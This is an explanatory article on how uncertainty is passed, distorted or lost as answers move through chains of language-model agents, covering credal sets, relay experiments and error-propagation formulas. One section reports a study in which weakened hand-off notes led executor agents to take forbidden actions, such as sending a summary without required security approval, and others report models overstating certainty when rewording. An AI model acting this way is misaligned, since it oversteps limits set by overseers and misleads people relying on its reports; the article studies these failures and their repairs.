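# Passing set-valued uncertainty through chains of AI agents

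## What does it mean to pass on an uncertain answer?

An AI agent is a program that takes in messages or data and produces an answer or an action. Most agents today run on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to write text. Developers often connect agents in a chain, where each agent's output becomes the next agent's input at a point called a hand-off. The first agent's answer is often uncertain, and researchers who study uncertainty propagation ask how that uncertainty reaches the end of the chain or gets lost along the way.

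According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), most work still deals with single questions and single answers, although language models now plan, use other software and exchange messages over many steps. Each step builds on earlier output, so errors in different steps are correlated, and a misreading at the start can recur in every later step. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats propagation as a separate problem from estimating how uncertain an answer is, correcting that estimate against outcomes, or explaining it to a person. An agent can estimate its own uncertainty well and still leave it out of the message it sends to the next agent.

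Suppose a factory ships pumps. Agent A examines a photograph and a sensor log and judges whether a part is faulty. Agent B uses A's judgement to predict whether the shipment will be late, since a faulty part must be replaced before the truck leaves. A leans towards "faulty" but is not sure. It could send B any of six kinds of message.

### Six forms of message

| Form | A's message | What B cannot recover from it |
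|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | Faulty | Whether A was nearly certain or nearly undecided |
| Hedge | Probably faulty | How probable |
| Probability | Faulty, 0.7 | How much evidence lies behind the 0.7 |
| Set of candidates | Faulty or sound | Which of the two is likelier |
| Probability range | Faulty, 0.6 to 0.8 | Whether some values in the range deserve more trust |
| Mass function | 0.6 on "faulty", 0.2 on "sound", 0.2 on "faulty or sound" | Which sources the weights rest on |

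The bare answer is the easiest to use, and many software interfaces accept nothing else. A form field, for example, may accept only "faulty" or "sound". Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe passing on only the answer as a many-to-one projection. A near-tie and a confident decision produce the same output, so nobody downstream can tell them apart. B can make its own estimate of how risky the answer is, but that does not recover the alternatives A was weighing.

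A hedge (a word such as "may" or "probably") at least keeps the direction of the doubt, but it may not preserve the amount. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares the numbers that language models attach to such words with a benchmark drawn from 20 human studies. "Possible" varied most across the models, and a few models did no better than chance when going from words to numbers and back. If A and B run on different models, the sender may use "probably" for one number and the receiver may read it as another. The hedge may also disappear, since Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, and Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, both found language models dropping hedges as they reword or relay text.

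If A passes on a probability, B can use it in calculations. But as Shi and colleagues point out, a single number merges different reasons for doubt. A might report 0.7 because the photograph is blurred, or because A has rarely seen this kind of part. The first problem calls for a new photograph and the second for a human expert, but B receives the same number either way. *LProp* (2026) describes the trade-off between a bare score, which leaves out the alternatives a later agent would need to revise the answer, and a full description of those alternatives, which takes more processing at every step.

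A set of candidates shows which answers A has ruled out but doesn't rank the rest. This isn't much use for a yes-or-no question, because A must either commit to one answer or send both, which gives B no information. Sets are more useful when there are more possible answers. If A had to name the defect and sent "crack or worn seal", that would rule out a wrong size, and B could check whether a crack and a worn seal take equally long to fix. If they do, B doesn't need to know which defect it is.

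The probability range brings in the central object of this subject. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, all of which the evidence allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one exact opinion. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

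P̲(E) = min P(E) and P̄(E) = max P(E), over all P in the credal set.

Theorists usually require the set to be closed and convex, which means that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. A's credal set contains every distribution that gives "faulty" a probability from 0.6 to 0.8. These distributions give "sound" a probability from 0.2 to 0.4, because the upper probability of an event is always one minus the lower probability of its opposite. With more than two possible answers, a list of separate ranges can lose the links between their probabilities, which the full credal set preserves.

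A mass function spreads weights that sum to one over sets of answers, whereas an ordinary probability distribution spreads them over single answers. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, explains it through a coded message whose meaning depends on which code the sender used. Suppose A can't fully interpret an entry in the sensor log because it doesn't know which software version the sensor was running. The probability is 0.6 that it was a version in which the entry means a fault, 0.2 that it was one in which the entry means the part is sound, and 0.2 that it was one in which the entry means nothing. The mass function assigns that last 0.2 to the set "faulty or sound" without dividing it between the two.

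B can work out two totals from the masses. The belief in an event is the total mass that implies it, here 0.6 for "faulty". The plausibility is the total mass compatible with it, here 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. These totals match the ends of the probability range. The two messages carry the same information when there are only two possible answers, but can carry different information when there are three or more. Denœux notes that every mass function corresponds to a credal set but not every credal set to a mass function. He also notes that the two theories have different rules for taking in new evidence, so two agents can start with the same numbers and end with different ones.

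### Chance and ignorance

Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the world and epistemic when it comes from not knowing enough about the world. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) gives the usual test, which is that more information, such as more training data, can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Many systems report only the aleatoric part. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that a model that outputs probabilities often commits to a single hypothesis learned from its data. Its probabilities then don't include any doubt about that hypothesis.

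Two coins can have the same estimated probability of heads on the next toss but call for different predictions after it. Suppose someone has watched the first coin land a hundred times, about half of them heads, while nobody has ever tossed the second, which may be biased either way. A reasoner who must give one number for the probability of heads will probably answer 0.5 for both. If each coin is then tossed once and lands heads, the estimate for the first hardly moves, but the estimate for the second should rise to 2/3 if the reasoner began by treating every possible bias as equally likely.

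Credal sets distinguish the two coins from the start, with {0.5} for the tested coin and the interval from 0 to 1 for the untested one. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) attribute the problem with single probabilities to the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one. Low confidence in heads then forces high confidence in tails, even for someone with no evidence for either. Lower probabilities don't have to sum to one, so they can be zero for both heads and tails.

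Defenders of single probabilities have a good reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under the name of resiliency. They argue that ordinary probability theory already captures the difference between the coins, because new evidence would shift one 0.5 further than the other. This seems right as a description of how a single reasoner with a complete model would update, whether or not it helps in choosing bets. But if A sends only 0.5, B can't tell whether one more head should count for a lot or for almost nothing. A could also send its model, as a distribution over possible biases, and B could then update using ordinary probability. However, B would also inherit A's starting assumption that all biases were equally likely, which isn't based on any observation.

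A range can be wide either because there is little evidence or because the evidence conflicts. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses have studied the second coin, and one reports a bias towards heads and the other a bias towards tails. The range stays wide although there is now plenty of evidence, so the width alone doesn't show whether evidence is scarce or conflicting.

### Series and parallel

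B's job is to answer a new question. A reported on a part and B has to report on a shipment, so B needs knowledge of its own to connect the two. This is passing a report on in series. B's knowledge consists of two ranges, which together with A's report make up the example:

- A gives the probability that the part is faulty as 0.6 to 0.8.
- If the part is faulty, B gives the probability of a late shipment as 0.7 to 0.9.
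- If the part is not faulty, B gives it as 0.1 to 0.3.

B's figures contain both kinds of doubt. Even if the part is sound, a truck may break down, and studying past shipments won't remove that doubt. B also doesn't know the exact rate of late deliveries, but more records would narrow the range.

Merging in parallel is a different operation. Suppose a second inspector, independent of A, examines the same part. A combination rule then has to turn two reports on one question into one. Here agreement can properly raise confidence. If each inspector gives 0.7, the two work from separate evidence, and faulty and sound parts are equally common, then the combined odds are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of about 0.84.

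An agent that only repeats what it heard cannot make such a gain. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models a chain that relays a single yes-or-no vote. If the vote starts with a lean of μ₀ towards the truth (zero would be a coin flip), and each of L independent steps preserves a share γ of the lean, then a lean of γᴸμ₀ remains at the end. With γ at 0.9, five steps leave 59 percent of the original lean. The intermediate agents are useful only if they add evidence, for example by looking something up or running a check.

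Real systems mix the two operations. Xia and colleagues describe workflows that follow a single path, then branch and merge, either by blending the branches' scores or by keeping only one branch. They also warn that when steps run in series, uncertainty about one thing can be mistaken for uncertainty about another. Once a 0.7 probability that the part is faulty is in a field marked "confidence", it is easy to misread as a 0.7 probability that the shipment is late.

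The need for separate rules has long been known. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, had one formula for combining its "certainty factors" sequentially and another for combining them in parallel. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013) shows that the general requirements MYCIN's designers placed on sequential combination are compatible with probability theory, but the formula they chose is not. In one worked case, the formula leaves out a link that affects the conclusion. B's third line in the shipment example contains such a link, since the rate of lateness for sound parts matters whenever A is not certain of a fault.

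### Two failures and four tests

A chain can pass on too little uncertainty or too much. Passing on too little leads to overconfidence. Suppose A sends the bare answer "faulty". B looks up its late-shipment rate for faulty parts and reports that the shipment will be late with probability 0.7 to 0.9. B has handled its input correctly, but its calculation leaves out the possibility that the part is sound, to which A gave a probability of up to 0.4. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering, in which one agent passes on a fragile judgement in a tidy form and the next agent takes that form as a sign of reliability.

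The second failure is a vacuous result, where every possibility remains open with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. For example, if each agent that relays A's range widens it by 0.1 at each end to be safe, 0.6 to 0.8 becomes 0 to 1 after six hand-offs. In a mass function, a vacuous report puts all the weight on the set of all answers. Such a report is never wrong, but the customer waiting for the pumps learns nothing from it.

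Any method of passing on uncertainty should meet four tests. The first is that its answers should be right as often as stated. For single probabilities, this is calibration, so about 70 percent of the parts that A rates at 0.7 should turn out faulty. For sets of answers, the measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. For a range of probabilities, the actual frequency should lie inside the range. Even if each agent passes this test, the chain's final output may still fail it. Xia and colleagues list as an open problem the conditions under which calibration survives a hand-off between models.

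The method should also stay informative, so it must not gain accuracy by giving ever wider answers. These two goals conflict, so a fair comparison of methods has to report both accuracy and informativeness.

Repeating a report should not strengthen it. Suppose A's message reaches B twice, once directly and once through a colleague who copied it. B has learned nothing from the copy, but if it multiplies the odds as it would for two independent inspectors, a probability of 0.7 rises to 0.84. A rule is idempotent if combining a report with itself returns the same report. Multiplying the odds is not idempotent, and neither, in general, is Dempster's rule, the standard way to merge mass functions, which assumes independent evidence. However, agreement between independent inspectors should strengthen the conclusion, and B can't tell from the numbers alone whether two matching reports are independent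 or one is a copy.

Finally, the order of merging should not change the result. Averaging two reports at a time is idempotent but fails this test. Suppose three inspectors put the probability that a part is faulty at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. Averaging the first two gives 0.7, and averaging that with 0.2 gives 0.45. Averaging 0.6 and 0.2 first gives 0.4, and averaging that with 0.8 gives 0.6. Whether the part looks more likely faulty than not would then depend on whose message arrived last. Multiplying odds gives the same answer in any order but is not idempotent.

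## What happens to doubt when language models hand answers on?

All four tests assume that a report reaches the next agent unchanged. But agents built on language models mostly exchange prose, and a model that relays a message usually rewrites it. Several research teams have measured how this rewriting affects expressions of doubt, and others have studied doubt that never gets into the message.

### Rewording a sentence

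Belem and colleagues use the term certainty distortion for a change in how certain a text sounds after a model rewords it. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. If a model turns an original text x₀ into a new version x₁, the change is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀),

and the distortion rate is the share of texts for which δ is not zero. A positive δ means that the new version sounds surer than the original. The measure is only about wording, so a rewrite can be true and still count as a distortion.

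Older classifiers, which score one text at a time, gave almost everything a high score and missed small changes. The team therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two versions side by side on a five-point scale, without telling it which was the original. The model judged each pair in both orders, and the team counted the pair as a tie if the two orders gave opposite results.

To check this judge against people, the team showed 240 pairs to 138 annotators and kept the answers of the 129 who passed quality checks. The annotators agreed only weakly with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-5.4-mini's rank correlation with the average human judgement was 0.47, while a typical annotator's was 0.34. It seems reasonable to use the model in place of a single annotator, but the rates below depend on distinctions that people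 often disagree about.

Five models then rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. At least half of the radiology sentences contained a hedge. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences in the style of the New York Times and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the expressed certainty.

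| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Some of the distortion in the news column may come from the genre, since journalists drop hedges too. But when the same judge compared the scientific sentences with news versions written by people, it found a change in only 23.9 percent. The comparison is rough because the journalists weren't following the same instruction as the models.

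Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one radiology example, a model changed a description of the heart's outline from "appears top normal in size" to a statement that the heart is a normal size. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano and Llama, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the scientific sentences. On the radiology sentences, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

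Some imbalance would arise automatically if most of the originals were hedged, since a very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative. To check for this, Belem and colleagues compared equally large groups of low-certainty and high-certainty originals. On the scientific sentences, every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the low-certainty group but lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50 percent of the high-certainty group. Distortion increased when the models always picked the most probable next word, so randomness in word choice doesn't explain it either.

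The team also had each model reword its own output up to five times, which is closer to a chain. With the scientific sentences, most of the change came at the first rewording, and the rates then levelled off. With the radiology sentences, the share that sounded surer than the original kept growing. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that share rose from 20 percent after one rewording to 40 percent after five. The share that sounded less sure stayed nearly flat. One possible reason is that the radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedges per hundred words, which left more to lose at each step. A developer who tests a single hand-off could therefore underestimate how much the expressed certainty will change over a longer chain.

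Asking the models to be careful helped somewhat. The fullest prompt told them to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty. Averaged across the models, it reduced distortion from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news rewrites. The instruction about certainty also brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. However, balance across many messages doesn't help agent B, which receives only one. Even with this prompt, there was about a 40 percent chance that the message's certainty had changed.

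Using a larger model doesn't reliably help either. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7 percent of the sentences, while the smaller Haiku distorted 74.8 percent. GPT-5.4 distorted slightly more than GPT-5.4-nano (46.1 against 44.3 percent), although it raised certainty less often. On radiology paraphrases, size made no consistent difference.

### A hundred relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara ran much longer chains, with 100 steps each, using only Gemini 3.0 Flash. They ran each chain 100 times. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent.

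One text in the study was an invented 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries. The study tracked 26 elements of it, such as names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges. On average, 8.8 were left at the end of the chain, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words. The town's name always survived, but about half of the hedges were gone after one step.

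Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret this as certainty inflation, because a budget that was "likely to increase" might reach the end of the chain as one that will increase. It is hard to tell from the counts how often that happened, since they tracked only two hedges, and the three claims they tracked had the same half-life of one step. In some chains, the doubtful claim may have disappeared along with its hedge, which loses information but doesn't make anyone overconfident.

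Another of their texts is closer to a set-valued answer. It set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data and said that each involves trade-offs. After 100 relays, an average of 0.91 views out of three remained, and 41 percent of the final texts no longer mentioned any trade-off. The researchers counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed views that survived in other words. Still, the result suggests that alternatives listed in ordinary prose can be lost when agents pass on whatever seems important.

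The study of certainty used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. They had the same factual content, but their wording ranged from very tentative ("speculative") to extreme ("mathematical fact"). The researchers scored each text's assertiveness from 0 to 10, and the initial scores ran from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 relays, all ten texts had an average score near 4.4, and the gap between the highest and the lowest had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. Hedged texts had risen by 0.51 to 1.78 points, and assertive texts had fallen by 1.29 to 2.60.

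People at the end of such a chain may not notice that anything is missing. In follow-up experiments, readers rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

### Inflation or convergence?

Both teams found that hedged texts tend to sound surer after models pass them on, but they differ about confident texts. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that confident texts lost more certainty than hedged texts gained, while Belem and colleagues found that most models strengthened tentative sentences more readily than they weakened confident ones.

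A simple model reconciles part of this. Suppose each relay moves a text's score one fifth of the way towards 4.4. A text at 2.4 rises to 2.8, and a text at 7.2 falls to about 6.6. If a sample contains three hedged texts for every assertive one, an observer will see three increases for every decrease and may conclude that the language model inflates certainty, when in fact it moves all scores towards the middle. The radiology sentences could show inflation partly for this reason, since many were chosen because they contained hedges.

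This can't be the whole explanation, because Belem and colleagues still found the imbalance when they compared equally large groups. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite even strengthened about 20 percent of the scientific sentences that already sounded confident. The middle may be higher for these models than for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The confident texts also differed. Most editors would cut "mathematical fact" from a paragraph about sweeteners, but a confident sentence from a scientific paper doesn't need toning down.

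The instructions probably matter as well. A model told to share "the important parts" of a message has to decide what to drop, and hedges are easier to drop than they would be in a paraphrase, which has to keep the content. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) supports this explanation. It repeated an earlier telephone-game experiment in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message as accurately as possible, then ran it without that instruction and with an instruction to be inaccurate. It concluded that the high fidelity in the original experiment came from the prompt and was not a natural property of the agents.

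Convergence is arguably worse for the receiver than inflation. If every hand-off added the same amount of certainty, B could subtract it. But after 100 relays, texts that began hedged scored an average of 4.29, and those that began assertive scored 4.54. That difference is too small for B to tell whether A was guessing or nearly certain.

### Doubt that stays with the sender

A message relayed word for word can still lose the sender's doubt if the message didn't express it. *Lost in Communication*, a study listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls this vanishing uncertainty. In its experiment, a subagent answers a question and an orchestrator, the agent in charge, relays the reply. The researchers applied four standard estimators of model uncertainty to both agents, using three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on tasks that involved recalling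 facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools.

The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed. This makes sense if the estimators measure a model's certainty about its own output. An orchestrator can repeat "the part is faulty" with low uncertainty whether the subagent's uncertainty was low or high. A developer who monitors only the last agent in a chain could then mistake that agent's low uncertainty score for a sign that the answer is reliable.

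One response is to estimate the inherited error separately, as the formulas in *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) do. Another, which Xia and colleagues call re-expression, is for the sender to include its own uncertainty in the message in a form that the receiver can inspect and use, for instance to give the message less weight.

### Confidence laundering

Shi and colleagues give an example in which a confident decision and a near-tie produce the same output. An agent must choose one of three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Both times it sends the first query to the search engine. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is about 0.23 in the confident case and 1.10 in the near-tie, almost the maximum for three options.

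The receiver has no way to tell the two cases apart if it receives only the query. Let Φ be the rule that turns the agent's probabilities π into a single query, and let g be any method the receiver uses to estimate risk from that query. If Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂), then g(Φ(π₁)) = g(Φ(π₂)), so the receiver must assign the same risk to both cases.

Shi and colleagues tested whether attaching an uncertainty signal to the upstream answer reduces confidence laundering. They ran several language models with and without the signal, and every model was less overconfident with it.

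They also compared different ways of sending the signal. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, searched the web to answer questions that require facts from several sources. For each question, the researchers sampled 20 answers, grouped them by meaning, and labelled the question uncertain if the answers were spread over many groups. A downstream predictor then had to tell the uncertain questions from the rest. The table gives its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen uncertain question as riskier than a randomly chosen certain one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

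| What the predictor received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 |
| Answer and the model's hidden state | 0.874 |

A hidden state is the list of numbers inside a model as it produces an answer. Shi and colleagues propose passing on the part that encodes the model's doubt, which they call latent uncertainty. A developer could convert it into a risk score, but that would reduce it to a single number again. The developer could instead turn it into a few vectors and add them to the next model's input, or pass on part of the internal state directly.

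Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has practical limits. The developer needs access to the internals of the sending model, and the receiving model must be able to use them. This rules out many chains that combine commercial models from different companies. People also can't read a hidden state, so an engineer who wanted to know why the chain's answer was uncertain would still need a summary in words.

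The experiment is also narrower than the proposal. The labels came from how much the model's own answers varied, so the predictor learned whether the answers were stable, not whether they were right. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain. The comparison did not test whether the extra information improved final answers. The written description alone achieved about two thirds of the improvement over sending only the answer, so a developer without access to hidden states could still gain a lot by asking the sender to describe its uncertainty.

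In this experiment, B could not have made up for a missing signal by assuming that harder questions get less certain answers. The researchers labelled 78 percent of the easy questions as highly uncertain, 82 percent of the medium ones and 77 percent of the hard ones.

### When a requirement becomes a caveat

Firm statements can also lose strength at a hand-off. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied restrictions that one agent has correctly identified and the next must obey. In one scenario, an agent has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewer notices this and says the summary must not go out. The hand-off note describes the missing approval as a formality, and the executor tries to send the summary.

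The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. In every run the reviewer had recognised the restriction. A second step wrote the hand-off note, and an executor without access to the full policy then chose an action. When the note simply stated the restriction, it always survived and the executor never took a forbidden action. Other notes were much less reliable:

| How the note was written | Restriction weakened or lost (%) | Forbidden action (%) |
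|---|---|---|
| Restriction stated directly | 0 | 0 |
| Compressed over several steps | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Compressed, but with structured fields kept | 27.8 | 0 |
| Approval left to the next agent | 76.7 | 60.8 |

The experiment shows that a correct judgement early in the chain offers little protection if a later note rephrases it. The results don't estimate how often restrictions fail in ordinary use, because the researchers designed each condition to encourage a particular kind of rewriting and simulated the longer sequences of steps within a single model response. They also set up the executor to treat the note as authoritative and caveats as no reason to stop.

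Across all conditions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning weakened restrictions in 70.4 percent of runs, compared with 22.7 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 16.2 percent for Qwen3.5-397B. Even so, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action.

Sun and colleagues then tried two repairs on the same 64 damaged notes, running each note twice. Without repair, the executor recognised the restriction in 6.2 percent of runs and took a forbidden action in 85.2 percent. The first repair put back the order to stop, the missing condition, the person who could approve, and a safe alternative. Recognition rose to 99.2 percent and forbidden actions fell to zero. The second repair left the notes unchanged and told the executor to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6 percent, but another agent that relied on the same notes without such a check could still go wrong.

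The restriction became more tentative, much as the assertive sweetener texts did, and this made the executor bolder. A developer therefore can't judge a hand-off only by whether the text sounds more or less certain than before. The next agent becomes bolder when a hand-off removes doubt from a reason to act or adds doubt to a reason to stop.

### Structured messages and final decisions

The rewording and relay experiments measured only the texts, not whether an agent at the end of the chain made a worse decision. They also used free prose, so they didn't test whether a number in a fixed field would preserve doubt better. More recent experiments address both questions, mostly with small models.

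Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained agents based on Qwen3-8B to give each answer a probability of being correct. One agent answered part of a question and passed its report to another, which answered the whole question. The system got 59 percent of the final answers right. When the researchers hid the first agent's probability from the second, accuracy dropped to 50 percent. Part of that drop could have occurred because the second agent had learned to expect a probability. But a system with the same structure, trained without any confidence signal, reached only 47.5 percent.

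In a version where two agents reported to a third, accuracy fell to 51.8 percent when the researchers left out the part of the training that matches stated probabilities to results. A system that passed on no confidence scored 54.8 percent, so a badly calibrated number can be worse than none. The full method still helped in chains with two and three hand-offs, and with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but the researchers didn't test models larger than 8 billion.

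Without such training, an agent may ignore the number. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, passed judgements along chains of three commercial models that all had the same background evidence. When a sender gave its position and confidence without reasons, the receivers largely discounted them. Written reasons without the numbers had considerably more influence. Receivers also moved part of the way back towards the conclusion they would have reached from the evidence alone. This can protect a chain against an earlier bad judgement, but it also means a carefully calculated probability may have little effect on the agent that receives it.

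Even perfectly accurate probabilities can leave out information needed for the final decision. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50 percent chance that the right one arrived, whichever connector it has seen. Combining the reports still gives 50 percent, although the agents could determine the answer by naming the connectors.

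In a fuller version of this task with 60 cases, combining exact probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the underlying facts gave 60. Probabilities did as well as facts in a different task, where three agents each read a separate sensor and the sensors' errors were independent. Sending all the facts can require more reasoning from the receiver. When one agent sent a table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, the receiver answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it got all 25 only when allowed more reasoning. The tasks were artificial and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in everyday use is unknown.

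None of these experiments sent a range of probabilities or a mass function down a chain and checked whether the range at the end still contained the true frequency. Even if training or prompting can get language models to produce well-formed messages of this kind, the messages would still have to survive the same rewriting that the hedges went through.

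## Can a single probability be passed down a chain safely?

If a message arrives intact and contains a single probability, probability theory gives an exact rule for how the receiver should use it.

### Exact propagation

In the shipment example, a delay can arise in two ways. Either the part is faulty and the shipment is late, or the part is sound and the shipment is late anyway. These can't both happen, so their probabilities add up. Each one equals the probability of the part's condition multiplied by the probability of a delay given that condition. This gives the law of total probability:

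P(late) = P(faulty) × P(late | faulty) + P(sound) × P(late | sound).

At the midpoints of the agents' ranges, the answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

B can pass the 0.62 to a third agent, C, which predicts whether the customer will cancel. If customers cancel 60 percent of late orders and 20 percent of on-time ones, C's answer is 0.62 × 0.6 + 0.38 × 0.2, or about 0.45. The same calculation works for a chain of any length.

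Errors in the first number shrink as they pass down the chain. B's formula simplifies to 0.2 + 0.6 × P(faulty), so if A's probability is 0.1 too high, B's is 0.06 too high and C's only 0.024. A's evidence loses influence at the same rate. Even if A were certain either way, C's answer could only move between 0.28 and 0.52. C is right to be unsure here, because the condition of one part is weak evidence of whether a customer will cancel.

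The result is exact only if each agent's rates fit the cases that reach it. If A is calibrated, B's 0.62 is calibrated too as long as the delay rates of 0.8 and 0.2 hold among the parts that A rates at 0.7. But if A tends to give 0.7 to old pump models whose replacement parts are hard to find, delays will be more common than B predicts, even though both agents' figures are correct for parts in general. C faces a similar problem if customers resent a delay more when a faulty part caused it, because C would then need information about the part as well as the delay.

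If A sends only its most likely answer, "faulty", B reports 0.8 instead of 0.62. The error is largest when the two answers are almost equally likely. Two parts with fault probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 should get almost the same forecast, about 0.5. But if A sends "faulty" for the first and "sound" for the second, B forecasts 0.8 and 0.2.

This can reverse the conclusion further down the chain. B's most likely answer is "late". If C is told only that, it puts the chance of a cancellation at 0.6 and predicts that the customer will cancel. The exact calculation gave 0.45, so the customer will probably not cancel. Knowing A's track record would only partly help B. If A's "faulty" verdicts are right 85 percent of the time, B can report 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.71, but this figure is correct only on average across A's verdicts.

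### Sending the evidence instead of the conclusion

So far B has had no opinion of its own about the part. If B knows something A didn't, such as a high fault rate in this batch, it needs both A's 0.7 and the probability A assigned before looking at the photograph and the log.

Bayes' rule is easiest to see in odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

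The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the part is faulty, divided by its probability if the part is sound. It measures the strength of A's evidence separately from A's starting odds. A probability of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. If A started at even odds, its evidence had a likelihood ratio of 7/3. If A started from a fault rate of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, the ratio was 21.

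Suppose the batch records give B a starting probability of 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying these odds by 7/3 gives even odds, a probability of 0.5, while multiplying them by 21 gives odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. The same report of 0.7 should therefore lead B to forecast a late shipment with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.74 in the second.

The starting fault rate also matters when merging reports. When two independent inspectors each reported 0.7, multiplying their odds correctly gave 0.84 only because faulty and sound parts were equally common. If both had started from a fault rate of 10 percent, a report of 0.7 would mean that each had found evidence 21 times as likely to come from a faulty part as from a sound one. The combined odds would then be 1/9 × 21 × 21 = 49, a probability of 0.98. Multiplying the reported odds would still give only 0.84, because it would count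 the low fault rate twice.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives the sum of the agents' log-likelihood ratios as the correct way to combine their votes if the votes are independent given the truth, but warns that communication between agents generally removes that independence. A sender also needs a definite base rate to report a likelihood ratio, and a language model that writes "0.7" may not have one.

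### Estimating inherited error

To apply the law of total probability, B must also know how its answer depends on A's. Few agents have a table of delay rates. *PropUQ-MAS* therefore uses a simpler quantity, the probability that a message is wrong.

The method treats every message as a point in a graph, with arrows from the earlier messages (its parents) that the agent used to write it. If two agents talk back and forth, each reply counts as a new point, so the arrows never form a loop. The method then needs two estimates:

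- The local error u is the probability that the agent makes a mistake of its own, whatever its inputs. A developer can ask the model for it or calculate it from the probabilities of the words the model produced.
- The acceptance rate α is the probability that the agent accepts an input if that input is wrong. The agent reports this itself.

If a parent message is wrong with probability r_parent, it contaminates the next message with probability α × r_parent. The next message is right only if the agent makes no mistake of its own and no parent contaminates it. Treating these events as independent and multiplying their probabilities gives the risk for the new message:

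r = 1 − (1 − u) × ∏(1 − α × r_parent),

where the product runs over all the parents. Suppose five agents work in a row, each with a local error of 0.1. The risk grows as follows:

| Agent | Risk if α = 1 | Risk if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

If every agent accepts everything it receives, a chain of five is right only if all five agents are, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If each agent catches half of the mistakes it receives, the chain's risk of error levels off at u / (1 − (1 − u)α), or about 0.18, where u = 0.1 is each agent's own error rate and α = 0.5 is the share of received mistakes it misses. A chain of a hundred such agents would be only slightly less reliable than a chain of five.

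The formula assumes that accepting a wrong input always produces a wrong output. This is too pessimistic for the shipment example, where B could wrongly believe that a part is faulty and still correctly predict a delay, because some shipments with sound parts are also late.

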